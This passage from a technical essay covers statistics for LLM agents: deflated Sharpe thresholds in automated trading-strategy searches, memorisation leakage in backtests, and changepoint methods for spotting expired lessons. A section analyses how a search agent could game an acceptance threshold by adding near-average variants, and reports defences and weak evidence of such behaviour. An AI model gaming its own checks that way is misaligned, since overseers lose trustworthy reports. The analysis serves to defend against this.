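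The August winner's threshold of 1.21 came from 102 trials whose Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48. With 7 trials and the same standard deviation, the threshold would have been 0.66 and the deflated Sharpe ratio about 0.99, so the strategy would have passed easily, shortly before its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18.

The full count can also be wrong. If 100 strategies are seven ideas with about 14 identical copies each, the luckiest is only the best of seven, and a threshold for 100 independent trials will reject good strategies. But strategies can also be correlated because of a shared influence, such as a rising market that lifts all of them. Because this influence moves all the scores together, the measured spread between them already excludes it, and the remaining luck comes from 100 separate draws. Lowering the count as well would correct for the correlation twice and make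 the threshold too low.

A single average correlation can't distinguish these cases. Anyone who uses a smaller count should examine which trials resemble each other and why, and report the results for both the smaller and the full count.

### Putting the threshold inside the search

Researchers usually calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio after a search has finished. In the November study, Gençay recalculated the threshold, K(N) times the standard deviation of the scores so far, after every trial. The search accepted a candidate only if it beat both the current threshold and the best strategy so far. At the end, the program checked the accepted strategy against the final threshold and reported "no certifiable discovery" if the strategy failed.

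This standard is lenient because a strategy can reach the threshold with a score that luck alone should produce on average, which corresponds to a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The August winner scored 1.69 against a threshold of 1.21, so it would have passed the final check.

### How mediocre strategies lower the threshold

Each new trial raises K, which raises the threshold, but it also changes the standard deviation of the scores, which can lower the threshold. Suppose the ledger contains N scores with sample variance V, and the next score equals their average. The sum of squared deviations stays at (N − 1)V, but the program now divides it by N instead of N − 1, so the variance falls to V(N − 1)/N. For large N, this lowers the standard deviation by a fraction of about 1/(2N).

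K grows roughly like √(2 ln N), so one more trial raises it by a fraction of about 1/(2N ln N). The net change in the threshold is therefore about

−(1/(2N)) · (1 − 1/ln N)

This is negative whenever N is at least 3. After a few dozen trials, any score within about one standard deviation of the average tends to lower the threshold.

For example, K is 2.07 for 30 trials, so if their Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.40, the threshold is 0.40 × 2.07, or 0.83. Adding 30 strategies with exactly average Sharpe ratios raises K to 2.35 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.28, so the threshold falls to 0.66. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.70 would fail before these additions and pass after them.

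An agent could benefit from this without understanding it, because a search that keeps proposing small variations produces average scores anyway. Using the effective number of trials during the search would make the problem worse. Near-copies raise the average correlation, which lowers the effective number, so K would fall along with the standard deviation. Gençay therefore uses the full count during the search and calculates the effective number only afterwards.

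Gençay proposes two defences. The first is a minimum variance, set before the experiment from earlier searches. It was 0.12, so the program never used a standard deviation below 0.35. With this minimum, the threshold in the example would dip to 0.76 and then recover to 0.81 as K kept growing. The second defence is a threshold that can't fall, which would stay at 0.83. However, one extremely bad strategy can widen the spread and raise this threshold permanently. After a strategy is accepted, trying unusual ideas could also raise the threshold and make that strategy fail the final check, which creates some incentive to avoid them.

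To test the defences, Gençay replayed 12 recorded searches and inserted 30 near-average strategies after trial 30. The ordinary threshold fell by a median of 0.18, compared with 0.05 for the threshold with a floor and zero for the one that couldn't fall. After the insertion, a new strategy passed the ordinary threshold in four searches, compared with one search under each defence.

The evidence that language models exploit the weakness themselves is slight. When the model saw a threshold that could fall, 69 percent of its candidates were near-copies, compared with 65 percent when it saw only raw results and 64 percent when it saw a threshold that couldn't fall. Each figure is the median of three searches, so the differences could easily be chance.

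### What 53 searches found

Gençay fixed the experiment's rules before running any of the 53 searches. In each search, GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 proposed up to 100 strategies for either 453 US stocks or 39 exchange-traded funds. The searches selected stock strategies using prices from 2017–2021, and Gençay then measured the results on prices from 2022–2025. For the funds, the selection period was 2007–2016 and the measurement period was 2017–2025.

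The 16 searches without a threshold each produced a strategy. On US stocks, the median later Sharpe ratio of these strategies was −0.22 with GPT-4.1 and 0.38 with Claude. Of the 37 searches with a threshold, 36 ended with no certifiable discovery. The other produced a strategy whose later Sharpe ratio was 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. All 53 intervals included zero.

The threshold clearly stopped the agents from reporting weak strategies, but Gençay planted no strategy with a real advantage, so the experiment doesn't show how many good ones it would also have rejected. The intervals typically extended 0.9 either side of the estimate, too wide to distinguish a worthless strategy from one with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.8. The searches also used the same prices and starting strategies, so the 36 refusals are not independent.

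If the trials had been independent and worthless, with an average score of zero, the best trial would have beaten the final threshold in about 43 percent of searches. It did so in only one in 37. The threshold was probably stricter than intended because many trials were near-copies and trading costs pushed the average score below zero.

Gençay also tried stopping a search once the threshold had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. This ended three searches after 8 or 9 trials, so each cost about $0.10 instead of $1.80. The rule saves money when there is no good strategy to find, but it misses any that would have appeared in later trials.

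### When the model has already seen the test period

A complete ledger of trials doesn't help detect a strategy that uses information from the future. In the August study, Gencay planted a strategy that traded on the next day's returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of about 35 in the first period and 52 in the held-out years, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00. Deflation corrects only for choosing among many trials, but this strategy's advantage came from using future returns.

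A language model can bring future information into a backtest through its weights. If its training data included articles from 2024, its weights may encode which stocks rose in 2023. Prices from 2023 are then not held-out data, even if the agent has never tested a strategy on them. Hiding later documents from the agent doesn't remove that information from the weights.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared six months of 2021 with six months of 2024, in which the market rose 13.8 and 13.4 percent. In the later period, the agents' total returns were 50 to 72 percent lower and their Sharpe ratios 51 to 62 percent lower. When the researchers removed news events, replaced prices or changed indicators, 69 to 82 percent of predictions stayed the same. In a separate test, GPT-4o and two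 other models scored between 85 and 93 percent on questions about past prices and market events.

These tests show that models have memorized a lot about past markets, but not how much of the fall in returns came from that memorization. The two periods differed in more than their overall return, and the agents' designers may have tuned them on older prices. It can also be reasonable for an agent to keep a prediction when only part of its evidence changes.

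The same researchers found stronger evidence by training two smaller models on stock data from 2020–2022 and testing them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52 to 72 percent for one model and from 55 to 77 percent for the other. On data the models had not seen, accuracy fell by about a fifth, so training had improved their test scores without making them better at predicting.

Remembering past markets doesn't guarantee trading profits. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on market data from 2004 to 2024. They included companies that were later delisted, so the test wasn't limited to survivors. On 91 randomly selected stocks, holding the shares gave an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Neither agent earned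 a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market explained. Any memory of the period should have helped the agents, so it can't explain why they did worse than holding the shares.

Short tests on a few stocks had made these agents look much better. The original FinMem paper reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla over six months. When Li, Kim and colleagues repeated the test over the same months, they got 0.93 with one model and 0.40 with another.

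The obvious solution is to test only on dates after the model's training data end, but this leaves little data. With one year of returns, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of returns for that ratio to be two standard errors above zero, and by then newer models will have replaced the one tested. Zhang's audit found a median test length of 12 months. Only 24 of the 75 papers had a test period known to come after training, and only one of the other 51 controlled for what the model might remember. About half of the 75 papers deducted no trading costs. Language models coded the papers for this audit, but a program checked every supporting quotation against the papers.

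### Hiding the names and dates

Another solution is to keep the old data but hide what they describe. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) gave agents futures data without dates or instrument names. The agents built prediction models and staked virtual money on them over four test years. None beat the platform's benchmark. In the main comparison, the benchmark returned 28.2 percent, while agents using Opus 5.5 averaged 20.2 percent. The agents still had some predictive skill. In separate experiments without staking, 98 percent of valid runs made predictions that correlated positively with outcomes in all four years.

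Many agents misjudged their models' skill because of how they tested them. Of 28 runs that set aside random days for validation, 26 reported a correlation more than 0.2 above the one they later achieved, which was usually around 0.1. They had not removed training days whose 20-day outcomes overlapped those of the validation days. Runs that validated on later dates generally reported correlations close to the ones they went on to achieve.

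The agents also had a practice year, which happened to go against the pattern of the much longer training history. Eight agents reversed their models' predictions to fit that one year, abandoning a good lesson from the longer history. Of the 25 stakes they placed on reversed predictions, 24 lost money, compared with 16 of the other 714.

Running more agents added little variety. When eight Opus agents received the same prompt, their daily results had an average correlation of 0.81. The Kish formula gives 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.81), or about 1.2 independent agents.

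### Live trading in 2026

Live trading avoids the memory problem, because nobody can train a model on prices that don't exist yet. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on two groups of agents. In February and March, 3,505 accounts traded 12 highly speculative cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days, paying a 2.3 percent fee on each trade. Only 16.2 percent of the accounts finished with a profit.

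The second group had 500 to 599 agents, mostly trading with virtual money at live prices from June to August. Over four days in August, they made money on 41 percent of their completed trades, compared with 50 percent for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The humans came from a leaderboard, which may have favoured successful traders, but the agents' virtual trades also left out some real costs. By late July the group had lost $217,000, and it would have lost $148,000 even without fees. These agents followed their users' settings and instructions, so the results provide little evidence about the automated searches described above, but they give reason to doubt high backtest returns from similar agents.

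Barton and colleagues also had to withdraw three of their own earlier findings. Groups of agents with identical instructions ended up about $3,500 apart, so a smaller difference between two strategies could be chance. When the researchers rechecked one result as data came in, its p-value went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277, so anyone who stopped at the first figure would have reported a discovery. A complete trial count therefore has to include the researchers' own analyses as well as the agents' backtests.

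## Detecting that the environment has changed

A lesson that no longer holds can still pass every test described so far, because only results from after the change count against it. The billing rule may have succeeded on 70 percent of questions in March and on 50 percent by July. The agent sees only individual successes and failures, and has to judge whether a run of failures comes from a real change or bad luck.

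### A break at a known date

Suppose the company announced that it moved its billing system on 1 June. The agent then has a date to test, and can use a method that the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. It fits one model to the whole record, then fits the same model separately to the results before and after the date. For each fit it adds up the squared errors, a total called the residual sum of squares (RSS). Two separate fits can't do worse than one, so the test asks whether they do better by more than chance should produce:

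F = ((RSS_whole − RSS_before − RSS_after) / k) / ((RSS_before + RSS_after) / (n − 2k))

Here n is the number of results and k is the number of quantities the model estimates in each period. For the billing rule, the model is a single success rate, so k is 1. Suppose the rule succeeded on 42 of 60 questions before the move and 20 of 40 after it. If successes are coded as 1 and failures as 0, the squared errors sum to 12.6 before the move, 10.0 after it, and 23.56 for the whole record. F is therefore 0.96 / (22.6 / 98), or 4.16. If nothing had changed, F would exceed 3.94 only 5 percent of the time, so the fall is narrowly significant.

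An investor would more often regress returns on some signal, with k equal to 2 for the intercept and the slope. The test can then detect that the signal has stopped predicting returns even if the average return hasn't changed.

### Searching for an unknown date

The 5 percent error rate holds only if the agent chooses the date without using the results. An agent that picks the date by looking for where failures start in its record has in effect tested every date and kept the most striking one, the same kind of selection that produces the winner's curse when choosing among rules.

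Donald Andrews worked out the correction in 1993. The analyst computes Chow's F at every date except those near the two ends, usually the first and last 15 percent of the record, and keeps the largest value. With one estimated quantity, this maximum must exceed about 8.7 to be significant at the 5 percent level. An analyst who kept using Chow's threshold would report a break in about 40 percent of long records that contain none. About 16 independent tests would require the same higher threshold. The search covers many more dates than that, but neighbouring dates split the record almost identically, so their F values are highly correlated. The billing rule's F of 4.16 is evidence of a change if the company announced the date, but very little evidence if the agent found the date by searching.

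Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. For a given number of breaks, their method finds the dates that leave the smallest total squared error, without trying every combination. It then tests whether one more break would reduce the error by more than chance, and stops adding breaks when it would not. This matters for lessons that expire and later become true again. If success goes from 70 percent to 50 and back to 70, any single split leaves a mixture of the two rates on at least one side, so the averages on each side may look alike.

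Even the best search can miss a real break. Gurdogan and Menz (2026), in *A Sharp Signal-to-Noise Threshold for Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Breakpoint Estimation*, study breaks in the variances and correlations of a group of series. A common estimator is sure to find the date of the break in a long enough record if the difference between the two periods exceeds the fluctuation within each period by a certain factor. Below that factor, it can fail. If t is the fraction of the record that comes before the break, the factor is at least 1/(2√(t(1 − t))). This minimum is 1 for a break in the middle of the record and 2.3 for a break with only the last 5 percent of the data after it. Recent changes, which an agent most needs to know about, are therefore especially hard to date. Gurdogan and Menz also warn that a passing anomaly or a corrupted stretch of data can produce the best-fitting date, so an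 analyst should treat that date only as a candidate.

### Testing again after every task

The Chow and Andrews tests are meant to be run once, on a finished record. If an agent instead repeats the test after every task and drops the rule at the first significant result, each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. For roughly normal data with no change, testing the accumulated results at the 5 percent level raises a false alarm in 14 percent of cases after five tests, 37 percent after 100 and 53 percent after 1,000, and a false alarm is certain if the agent continues long enough.

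Sequential monitoring sets its threshold for the whole stream of decisions instead of for one test. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. A constant threshold fixes the average time between false alarms, for example at 1,000 tasks. A threshold that rises over time can instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but the longer a lesson has been in use, the more evidence the agent needs to react. A constant threshold is usually more practical for lessons that an agent checks indefinitely and can restore after a false alarm.

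### Page's CUSUM

The classic method with a constant threshold is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician Ewan Page introduced in 1954. The agent needs the success rate while the lesson is good, p0, and a lower rate that it wants to detect, p1. It then follows these steps:

1. Start with S = 0.
2. After a success, the score x is ln(p1/p0). After a failure, it is ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)).
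3. Replace S with max(0, S + x).
4. Raise an alarm if S reaches the threshold h. Otherwise go on to the next task.

For a fall from 70 to 50 percent, a success scores ln(0.5/0.7), or −0.34, and a failure scores ln(0.5/0.3), or +0.51. Eight tasks might go like this:

| Task | Result | Score | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | −0.34 | 0 |
| 2 | failure | +0.51 | 0.51 |
| 3 | success | −0.34 | 0.17 |
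| 4 | success | −0.34 | 0 |
| 5 | failure | +0.51 | 0.51 |
| 6 | failure | +0.51 | 1.02 |
| 7 | success | −0.34 | 0.69 |
| 8 | failure | +0.51 | 1.20 |

With a threshold of about 4.2, false alarms come once per 1,000 tasks on average. After these eight tasks, six more failures in a row would trigger an alarm.

The method is quick because the sum cannot fall below zero. While the rule works, the scores average −0.08 per task, so without the floor the sum would stand near −41 after 500 good tasks. If the rule then expired, the agent would need about 470 more tasks to bring the sum back to zero. An agent that used a single betting test of the kind PACE uses, and never restarted it, would have the same problem because its wealth would shrink to almost nothing while the rule worked.

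A CUSUM tuned to one size of change can be slow to react to another. In this example, the scores average almost exactly zero at about 60 percent success, so after a fall from 70 to 60 percent the running total fluctuates instead of rising steadily. Considering every possible new level at once and using the one that fits best solves this, but doing so directly takes longer with each observation. Fan and colleagues build on FOCuS, an exact shortcut whose computation per observation grows only with the logarithm of the record's length.

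Page's method also assumes that results are independent. When they are correlated, bad results tend to arrive together, and a CUSUM that treats them as separate evidence raises too many false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Fan and colleagues subtract from each observation the part that earlier observations predict, then look for a change in the remainder. They were motivated by a telecommunications network, where faults or configuration changes cause sudden drops in measurements that are strongly correlated even on a normal day. The correction makes the test valid again, but it doesn't recover the information lost to correlation. If the correlation between neighbouring observations is 0.5 and fades steadily as observations get further apart, a shift of a given size takes about three times as long to detect. The factor is (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), the same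 expression that increased the variance of the hedge fund's Sharpe ratio.

### Bayesian online changepoint detection

The Bayesian method that Ryan Adams and David MacKay proposed in 2007 produces a probability for every possible date of the last change, whereas a CUSUM produces one number and an alarm. The Bayesian method keeps a probability for each possible run length, which is the number of observations since the last change.

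When a new result arrives, the agent multiplies the probability of each run length by the chance of that result under that run length. It estimates this chance from only the last three results for a run length of 3, and from the last 500 for a run length of 500. It then moves most of each probability up to the next run length, to cover the case where nothing changed, and a small share to a run length of zero, to cover the case where something did. The size of that share depends on how often the agent expects changes. The agent then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

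Suppose a rule has succeeded 95 percent of the time for a thousand tasks and has just failed three times in a row. The agent puts 90 percent on a long run and 10 percent on a change three tasks ago. The long run predicts another failure with probability 0.05. The short run contains only three failures, and if the agent began with no opinion about the new success rate, it predicts a failure with probability 0.8. The next task fails too. The two weights become 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of a recent change jumps from 10 to 64 percent. (This leaves out the small chance of a change at the latest task.)

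An agent can use the full distribution to judge which past results probably still apply. But the probabilities are only as accurate as the assumptions behind them. If the agent assumes a change every 100 tasks and the true figure is one in 10,000, it will suspect changes far too readily. The method does not limit the rate of false alarms when the assumed model is wrong.

### E-detectors

Jaehyeok Shin, Aaditya Ramdas and Alessandro Rinaldo developed e-detectors to provide such a limit without a full model of the data. They build on the e-process, the running measure of evidence in PACE. An e-detector starts a new e-process at every task and adds up their current values. For the billing rule, the update can be as simple as

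M = (M + 1) × 0.714 after a success, or (M + 1) × 1.667 after a failure

The added 1 is the starting value of the new process, and the two multipliers are 0.5/0.7 and 0.5/0.3, which are the CUSUM's scores before taking logarithms. The agent raises an alarm when M reaches 1,000.

If the rule still works, false alarms are guaranteed to come at least 1,000 tasks apart on average. While the rule works, each e-process has an expected value of at most 1, no matter how the stopping time is chosen. One process starts with each task, so the expected value of the sum at the alarm is at most the expected number of tasks. The sum is at least 1,000 at the alarm, so the expected number of tasks is also at least 1,000.

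"Still works" here means only that each task has at least a 70 percent chance of success, given everything that came before. The chance may vary from task to task in ways the agent doesn't know. But the guarantee holds only if the 70 percent baseline is correct. If a search inflated the estimate to 70 percent when the true rate was always 60, alarms will come early although nothing has changed.

### How long detection takes

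These methods share a trade-off between speed and false alarms. Let A be the required average number of tasks between false alarms. A CUSUM with its threshold at ln A has the same guarantee as the e-detector, because it follows only the best of the processes that the e-detector adds together. After the success rate falls to p1, its sum rises by an average of

D = p1 · ln(p1/p0) + (1 − p1) · ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))

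per task. D is the information per observation, a measure of how different results look after the change. The sum has to climb to ln A at a rate of D, so

detection delay ≈ ln(A) / D

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms must be very rare, no method can do appreciably better than this in the worst case. The table uses one false alarm per 1,000 tasks, so ln A is 6.9.

| Success rate before | Success rate after | Information per task | Delay in tasks |
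|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 0.830 | 8 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.339 | 20 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.154 | 45 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.087 | 80 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.023 | 310 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.021 | 330 |

A reliable rule is easier to monitor than a mediocre one because each failure is stronger evidence that something has changed. If a rule's success rate falls from 95 to 50 percent, the agent can detect the drop within about eight tasks. Detecting the billing rule's drop from 70 to 50 percent takes about 80 tasks, during which the agent fails about 16 more times than it would have before the change.

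The formula sets the threshold higher than necessary, which slows detection. A threshold of 6.9 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 tasks between false alarms, but for the billing rule the real average is roughly 15,000. Lowering the threshold to 4.2 brings that average down to 1,000 and cuts the detection delay to about 40 tasks. For the fall from 95 to 50 percent, the same adjustment shortens the delay by only about one task. Fan and colleagues also find that thresholds from formulas tend to be too high, and recommend setting them by simulation. An agent can do this in seconds by generating long random sequences with a 70 percent success rate and counting how often each threshold raises a false alarm.

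Because the delay depends on the logarithm of A, making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay. Going from one per 1,000 tasks to one per 10,000 lengthens the delay by a third. An agent needs rarer false alarms when it monitors many lessons at once. If it uses 50 lessons on every task and each has one false alarm per 1,000 tasks, some lesson will raise a false alarm about every 20 tasks. To bring the rate for the whole library back to one per 1,000, the agent must set each lesson's rate to one per 50,000. According to the formula, the agent will then take 124 tasks to notice the billing rule's fall.

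The delay is measured in uses of the lesson, not time. If only one question in ten involves a customer's country, 80 uses take 800 questions. A rule for closing the annual accounts is used only once a year, so it may never produce enough results for any of these methods to work.

### When a trading strategy stops working

Suppose a strategy's true Sharpe ratio drops from 1 to 0. For normally distributed returns, D is half the square of the change in the ratio, or 0.5 per year. Recording returns more often doesn't help, just as it doesn't reduce the standard error of the Sharpe ratio. With one false alarm per 1,000 trading days, or about four years, the formula gives a delay of 6.9/0.5, nearly 14 years.

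That figure can't be right, because the investor would see several false alarms before the real one. The formula is accurate only when false alarms are much rarer than detections. There is an exact solution for returns that arrive almost continuously. If the threshold is h, false alarms are (e^h − h − 1)/D apart on average, and the delay is (h − 1 + e^(−h))/D if the sum is at zero when the strategy fails.

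| Average years between false alarms | Average years to detect the failure |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 6.1 |

An investor willing to dismiss a good strategy by mistake once every 20 years will hold a failed one for more than three years on average. Accepting such a mistake every four years shortens the delay to a year and a half. These figures assume a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good. For a strategy with a ratio of 0.5, D is only a quarter as large, so every delay in the table is four times as long if false alarms are also four times as far apart. Investors therefore can't detect the failure of an ordinary strategy from returns alone early enough to be of much use.

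Changes in volatility show up far sooner. If daily returns are normal and their standard deviation doubles, D is 0.81 per day, and the formula gives a delay of about nine trading days. Real returns have fatter tails than a normal distribution, so an investor would need a higher threshold to avoid an alarm at every market shock.

### Break detection in competition

Two competitions have measured how well current methods detect breaks. ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, runs them with CrunchDAO, a platform for prediction contests. According to CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab Structural Break Challenge* (2025), entrants in the first competition received about 10,000 labelled series for training, each with 1,000 to 5,000 observations. Each series had a marked date, and the entrant's program had to score how likely it was that the process had changed at that date. The changes could affect the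 mean, the variance, the shape of the distribution or the dependence between observations. As in Chow's problem, the date was supplied, but entrants did not know what kind of change to look for.

CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab Structural Break Open Benchmark Challenge* reports an AUC of 89.85 percent for the runner-up, 88.34 percent for seventh place and 86.72 percent for tenth. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen series with a break gets a higher score than a randomly chosen series without one, so guessing gives 50 percent.

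These scores are good for ranking series but would be mediocre for raising alarms. If the scores of stable series and of series with breaks follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 88.34 percent means that a threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of the stable series catches only about half of the breaks. If an agent checks its lessons with such a detector and one in 20 has expired, about two in three of its alarms will be false.

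In *Structural Break Detection*, the seventh-place entrant, Inni Dynamics, describes a classifier trained on several hundred statistics, many of them ratios between the periods before and after the date. The most influential was the index of dispersion, a measure of spread, for the whole series. It supplied up to 42 percent of the total feature importance at first, and about 24 percent after the entrant added other features. Because this statistic doesn't compare the two periods, some of the classifier's score may come from regularities in how the organisers built the dataset, which an agent's own records would not share.

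When many detectors are compared, the one that scores best may have done so by luck. *Performance Summary*, another entrant's comparison of 25 detectors, ranks them on two validation datasets. The top two on one dataset came sixth and tenth on the other.

The 2026 competition is closer to an agent's situation. Under the rules in CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab Structural Break Challenge* (2026), a program first receives 1,000 to 5,000 observations that contain no break. Another 10 to 1,000 observations then arrive one at a time. After each one, the program must output its confidence that a break has already happened before it receives the next. Half of the series contain a break at an unknown point in this second part, and the rest contain none. According to CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab x Crunch* (2026), the format changed because real breaks come without a marked boundary, and the harm from missing one grows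 with every observation that a model continues to treat as normal.

The scoring also had to change. Breaks accumulate over time, so a program could do well on an ordinary AUC by raising its confidence at every step without looking at the data. The new measure compares only series that have reached the same step, then averages over steps, giving more weight to steps with many series both with and without a break. Its values are not comparable with the 2025 scores. It also measures ranking across thousands of series, but an agent watching a single lesson has nothing to rank it against and needs a threshold. The organisers plan to announce the winners at ADIA Lab's symposium on 26–28 October 2026.

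Language-model agents can also build detectors. In *EvoTS-Agent* (Jiang, Langham-Lopez and colleagues, 2026), an agent chose among eight detection methods, wrote and ran the code, and kept any change that raised its validation score. One of the four tests used longer sequences with several breaks, made by joining pieces of the ADIA series. The agent was given each complete sequence and had to locate every break to within 10 observations. It was scored on F1, which combines precision (the share of reported breaks that are real) and recall (the share of real breaks that are reported). Average F1 ranged from 0.44 to 0.67, depending on the language model. Locating breaks in a complete sequence is a different task from either competition's, so these scores don't show whether the agent would have beaten the entrants.

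These results show the selection problem described earlier. Jiang and colleagues take peaks such as the perfect 1.00 on the ADIA sequences as a sign of the method's strength, but that score was the best of 12 runs. On recordings of honey-bee dances, one run reached a validation F1 of 0.86, but no run scored above 0.68 on the test data. The method also needs validation data in which someone has already marked the true breaks, which an agent rarely has for its own lessons.

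The bee data also show that detectors balance missed breaks against false alarms differently. One method found every break, but only 16 percent of its reports were real, while another found a third of the breaks and 92 percent of its reports were real. Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection*, argue that no single method suits all data, since a CUSUM works well for shifts in an average and Bai and Perron's method for several breaks in a regression. Their program runs ten methods and can require at least five to agree. Agreement is reassuring, but all ten methods use the same data, so a chance fluctuation can mislead several of them at once.

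### What to monitor

Most of the examples so far involve monitoring the results of using a lesson, but a success rate also depends on which tasks arrive. Suppose the billing rule succeeds on 80 percent of questions about domestic customers and 50 percent of those about foreign customers. Without the rule, the agent would succeed on 60 and 30 percent. If the share of questions about foreign customers rises from 20 to 60 percent, the overall success rate falls from 74 to 62 percent. A CUSUM may well raise an alarm, even though the rule still adds 20 points for both groups.

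A change in the inputs doesn't necessarily invalidate a lesson, but it does invalidate a comparison with the old average, which can make a sound lesson seem to have failed. The agent can avoid this false alarm by keeping a separate record for each kind of task, though each record will then contain fewer results. Monitoring the inputs is still worthwhile because it doesn't require correct answers and can show that the agent is now applying a lesson to cases on which it never tested it. That is a reason to test the lesson on those cases rather than delete it.

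A steady success rate can also be misleading. If a better language model now gets 70 percent of the questions right with or without the billing rule, the rule has become useless but the success rate hasn't changed. Run and Ding's standard compares using a lesson with ignoring it, so the most direct check is to monitor that difference. The agent can pair attempts as PACE does, answering some questions both with and without the rule and counting those where only one attempt succeeds. Suppose that only the attempt with the rule used to succeed on 25 percent of questions, and only the attempt without it on 5 percent, but now each happens on 15 percent. The delay formula gives a detection delay of about 80 questions, the same as for the fall from 70 to 50 percent, but each question requires two runs. The advantage of pairing is that a harder mix of questions won't by itself look like a failure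 of the rule.

The size of an agent's errors can be more informative than a record of success and failure. An agent that forecasts sales can detect a small drift sooner by tracking how far off each forecast was than by counting the forecasts that missed by more than some limit. Error messages are even more informative when they are normally rare. If a tool's share of failed calls rises from 1 to 30 percent, the formula gives a detection delay of about nine calls.

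An agent can detect a change before anyone knows the correct answers by monitoring relations between variables. If the billing and profile tables have agreed on a customer's country 97 percent of the time for a year, and agreement starts to fall in June, something has happened to one of them, though the drop doesn't show which. The agent can check every customer in the database every night, without waiting for a question or for someone to mark an answer wrong. With thousands of comparisons a day, it can detect the change in a day instead of after 80 questions.

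The change also has to show up in the quantities being monitored. Analysts with many data series often reduce them to principal components, the few combinations that account for most of the variation. Gurdogan and Menz did this for 200 large US stocks between 2005 and 2010, and the curve they used to estimate the break date was much smoother than the one from a single market fund. They also show that the reduction hides a break completely if the change lies entirely in the discarded combinations. An agent that monitors only its average score over all tasks runs the same risk, because a lesson that matters for one customer in a hundred can fail completely while moving the average by less than a point.

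An alarm gives at most the date and direction of a change. Lukassen and colleagues use a language model to look for an explanation, either in its knowledge of public events or in documents the user supplies. Almost any date has some event near it, so a plausible explanation adds little unless it implies a prediction that the agent can check. For the billing rule, the agent can simply look up when the system last updated the table.

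## Telling a lucky lesson from an expired one

A detector can show that a lesson now does worse than its record, but the record may have overstated how well the lesson worked. If the billing rule succeeded on 70 percent of questions in March and 50 percent in July, it may have expired, or it may never have worked.

Which explanation is more likely depends on how the agent chose the rule. If one candidate in ten is good, a rule that scored 14 out of 20 has a 37 percent chance of being good, as calculated earlier. Suppose a tenth of good rules expire by July. Then 3.7 percent of the rules with this record are good ones that expired and 63 percent never worked, so luck explains 94 percent of the cases where the agent finds a 50 percent success rate. Luck would practically never produce a record of 1,400 out of 2,000, so if a rule with that record fell to 50 percent, something would almost certainly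 have changed.

The two causes call for different responses, and each response makes the other problem worse. An agent that keeps adopting lucky lessons needs to test each candidate on more tasks before adopting it. An agent whose lessons keep expiring needs to update faster and rely less on old results. If the agent mistakes luck for change and starts judging rules on their latest 10 tasks instead of 20, the luckiest of 40 worthless rules will score 83 percent on average instead of 74. The environment may change again before the tests are finished if the agent mistakes change for luck and tests every rule on 120 tasks.

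### Monitoring against an inflated score

An agent can mistake luck for change if it monitors a rule against the score that got the rule selected. For example, a CUSUM might be set to detect a fall in success rate from 70 to 50 percent, with one false alarm per 1,000 tasks. If the billing rule is worthless and has always succeeded half the time, the alarm comes after about 40 uses even though nothing has changed. It would come just as quickly if a good rule had expired on the day the agent adopted it.

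The error can be large. If an agent monitored itself against one of the 16-item selection scores in Hu and Tang's main experiment, its performance would appear to fall by 13 to 20 points as soon as it met new tasks.

One correction is to shrink a rule's score when the agent admits it. If a rule that scored 14 out of 20 has a 37 percent chance of a true rate of 70 percent and otherwise has a rate of 50 percent, its expected rate is 0.37 × 70 + 0.63 × 50, or about 57 percent. This is the right average over many such rules, although each rule's true rate is either 50 or 70 percent. If the agent monitors against 57 percent, still looking for a 20-point fall and allowing one false alarm per 1,000 tasks, a worthless rule triggers an alarm after roughly 200 tasks instead of 40. But the agent also needs about 200 tasks to notice when a good rule falls from 70 to 50 percent.

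Measuring the chosen rule again on fresh tasks works better. With 100 new tasks from the same period, the standard error is about 5 points, small enough to tell 50 percent from 70. The new baseline will still be somewhat wrong. If it comes out at 70 percent when the true rate is 64, false alarms will be about four times as frequent as intended. The agent could use its first 100 real tasks as the fresh ones, which requires no extra testing, but a change during those tasks would lower the baseline and make the change harder to detect.

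Investors face the same choice of baseline. A fresh measurement is more suitable than Harvey and Liu's haircut Sharpe ratio, because the haircut ratio doesn't estimate what a strategy will earn. It adjusts the strategy's statistical significance to account for many tests, then expresses the result as a Sharpe ratio.

### Stock returns before and after publication

Finance has an unusually good natural experiment for separating luck from change. Researchers publish characteristics of companies, such as a low price relative to earnings, that seem to predict which shares will do best. Each paper uses data up to some date and is published a few years later. Returns between those two dates weren't in the researchers' data, so their selection can't have inflated them, and most investors haven't yet read the paper.

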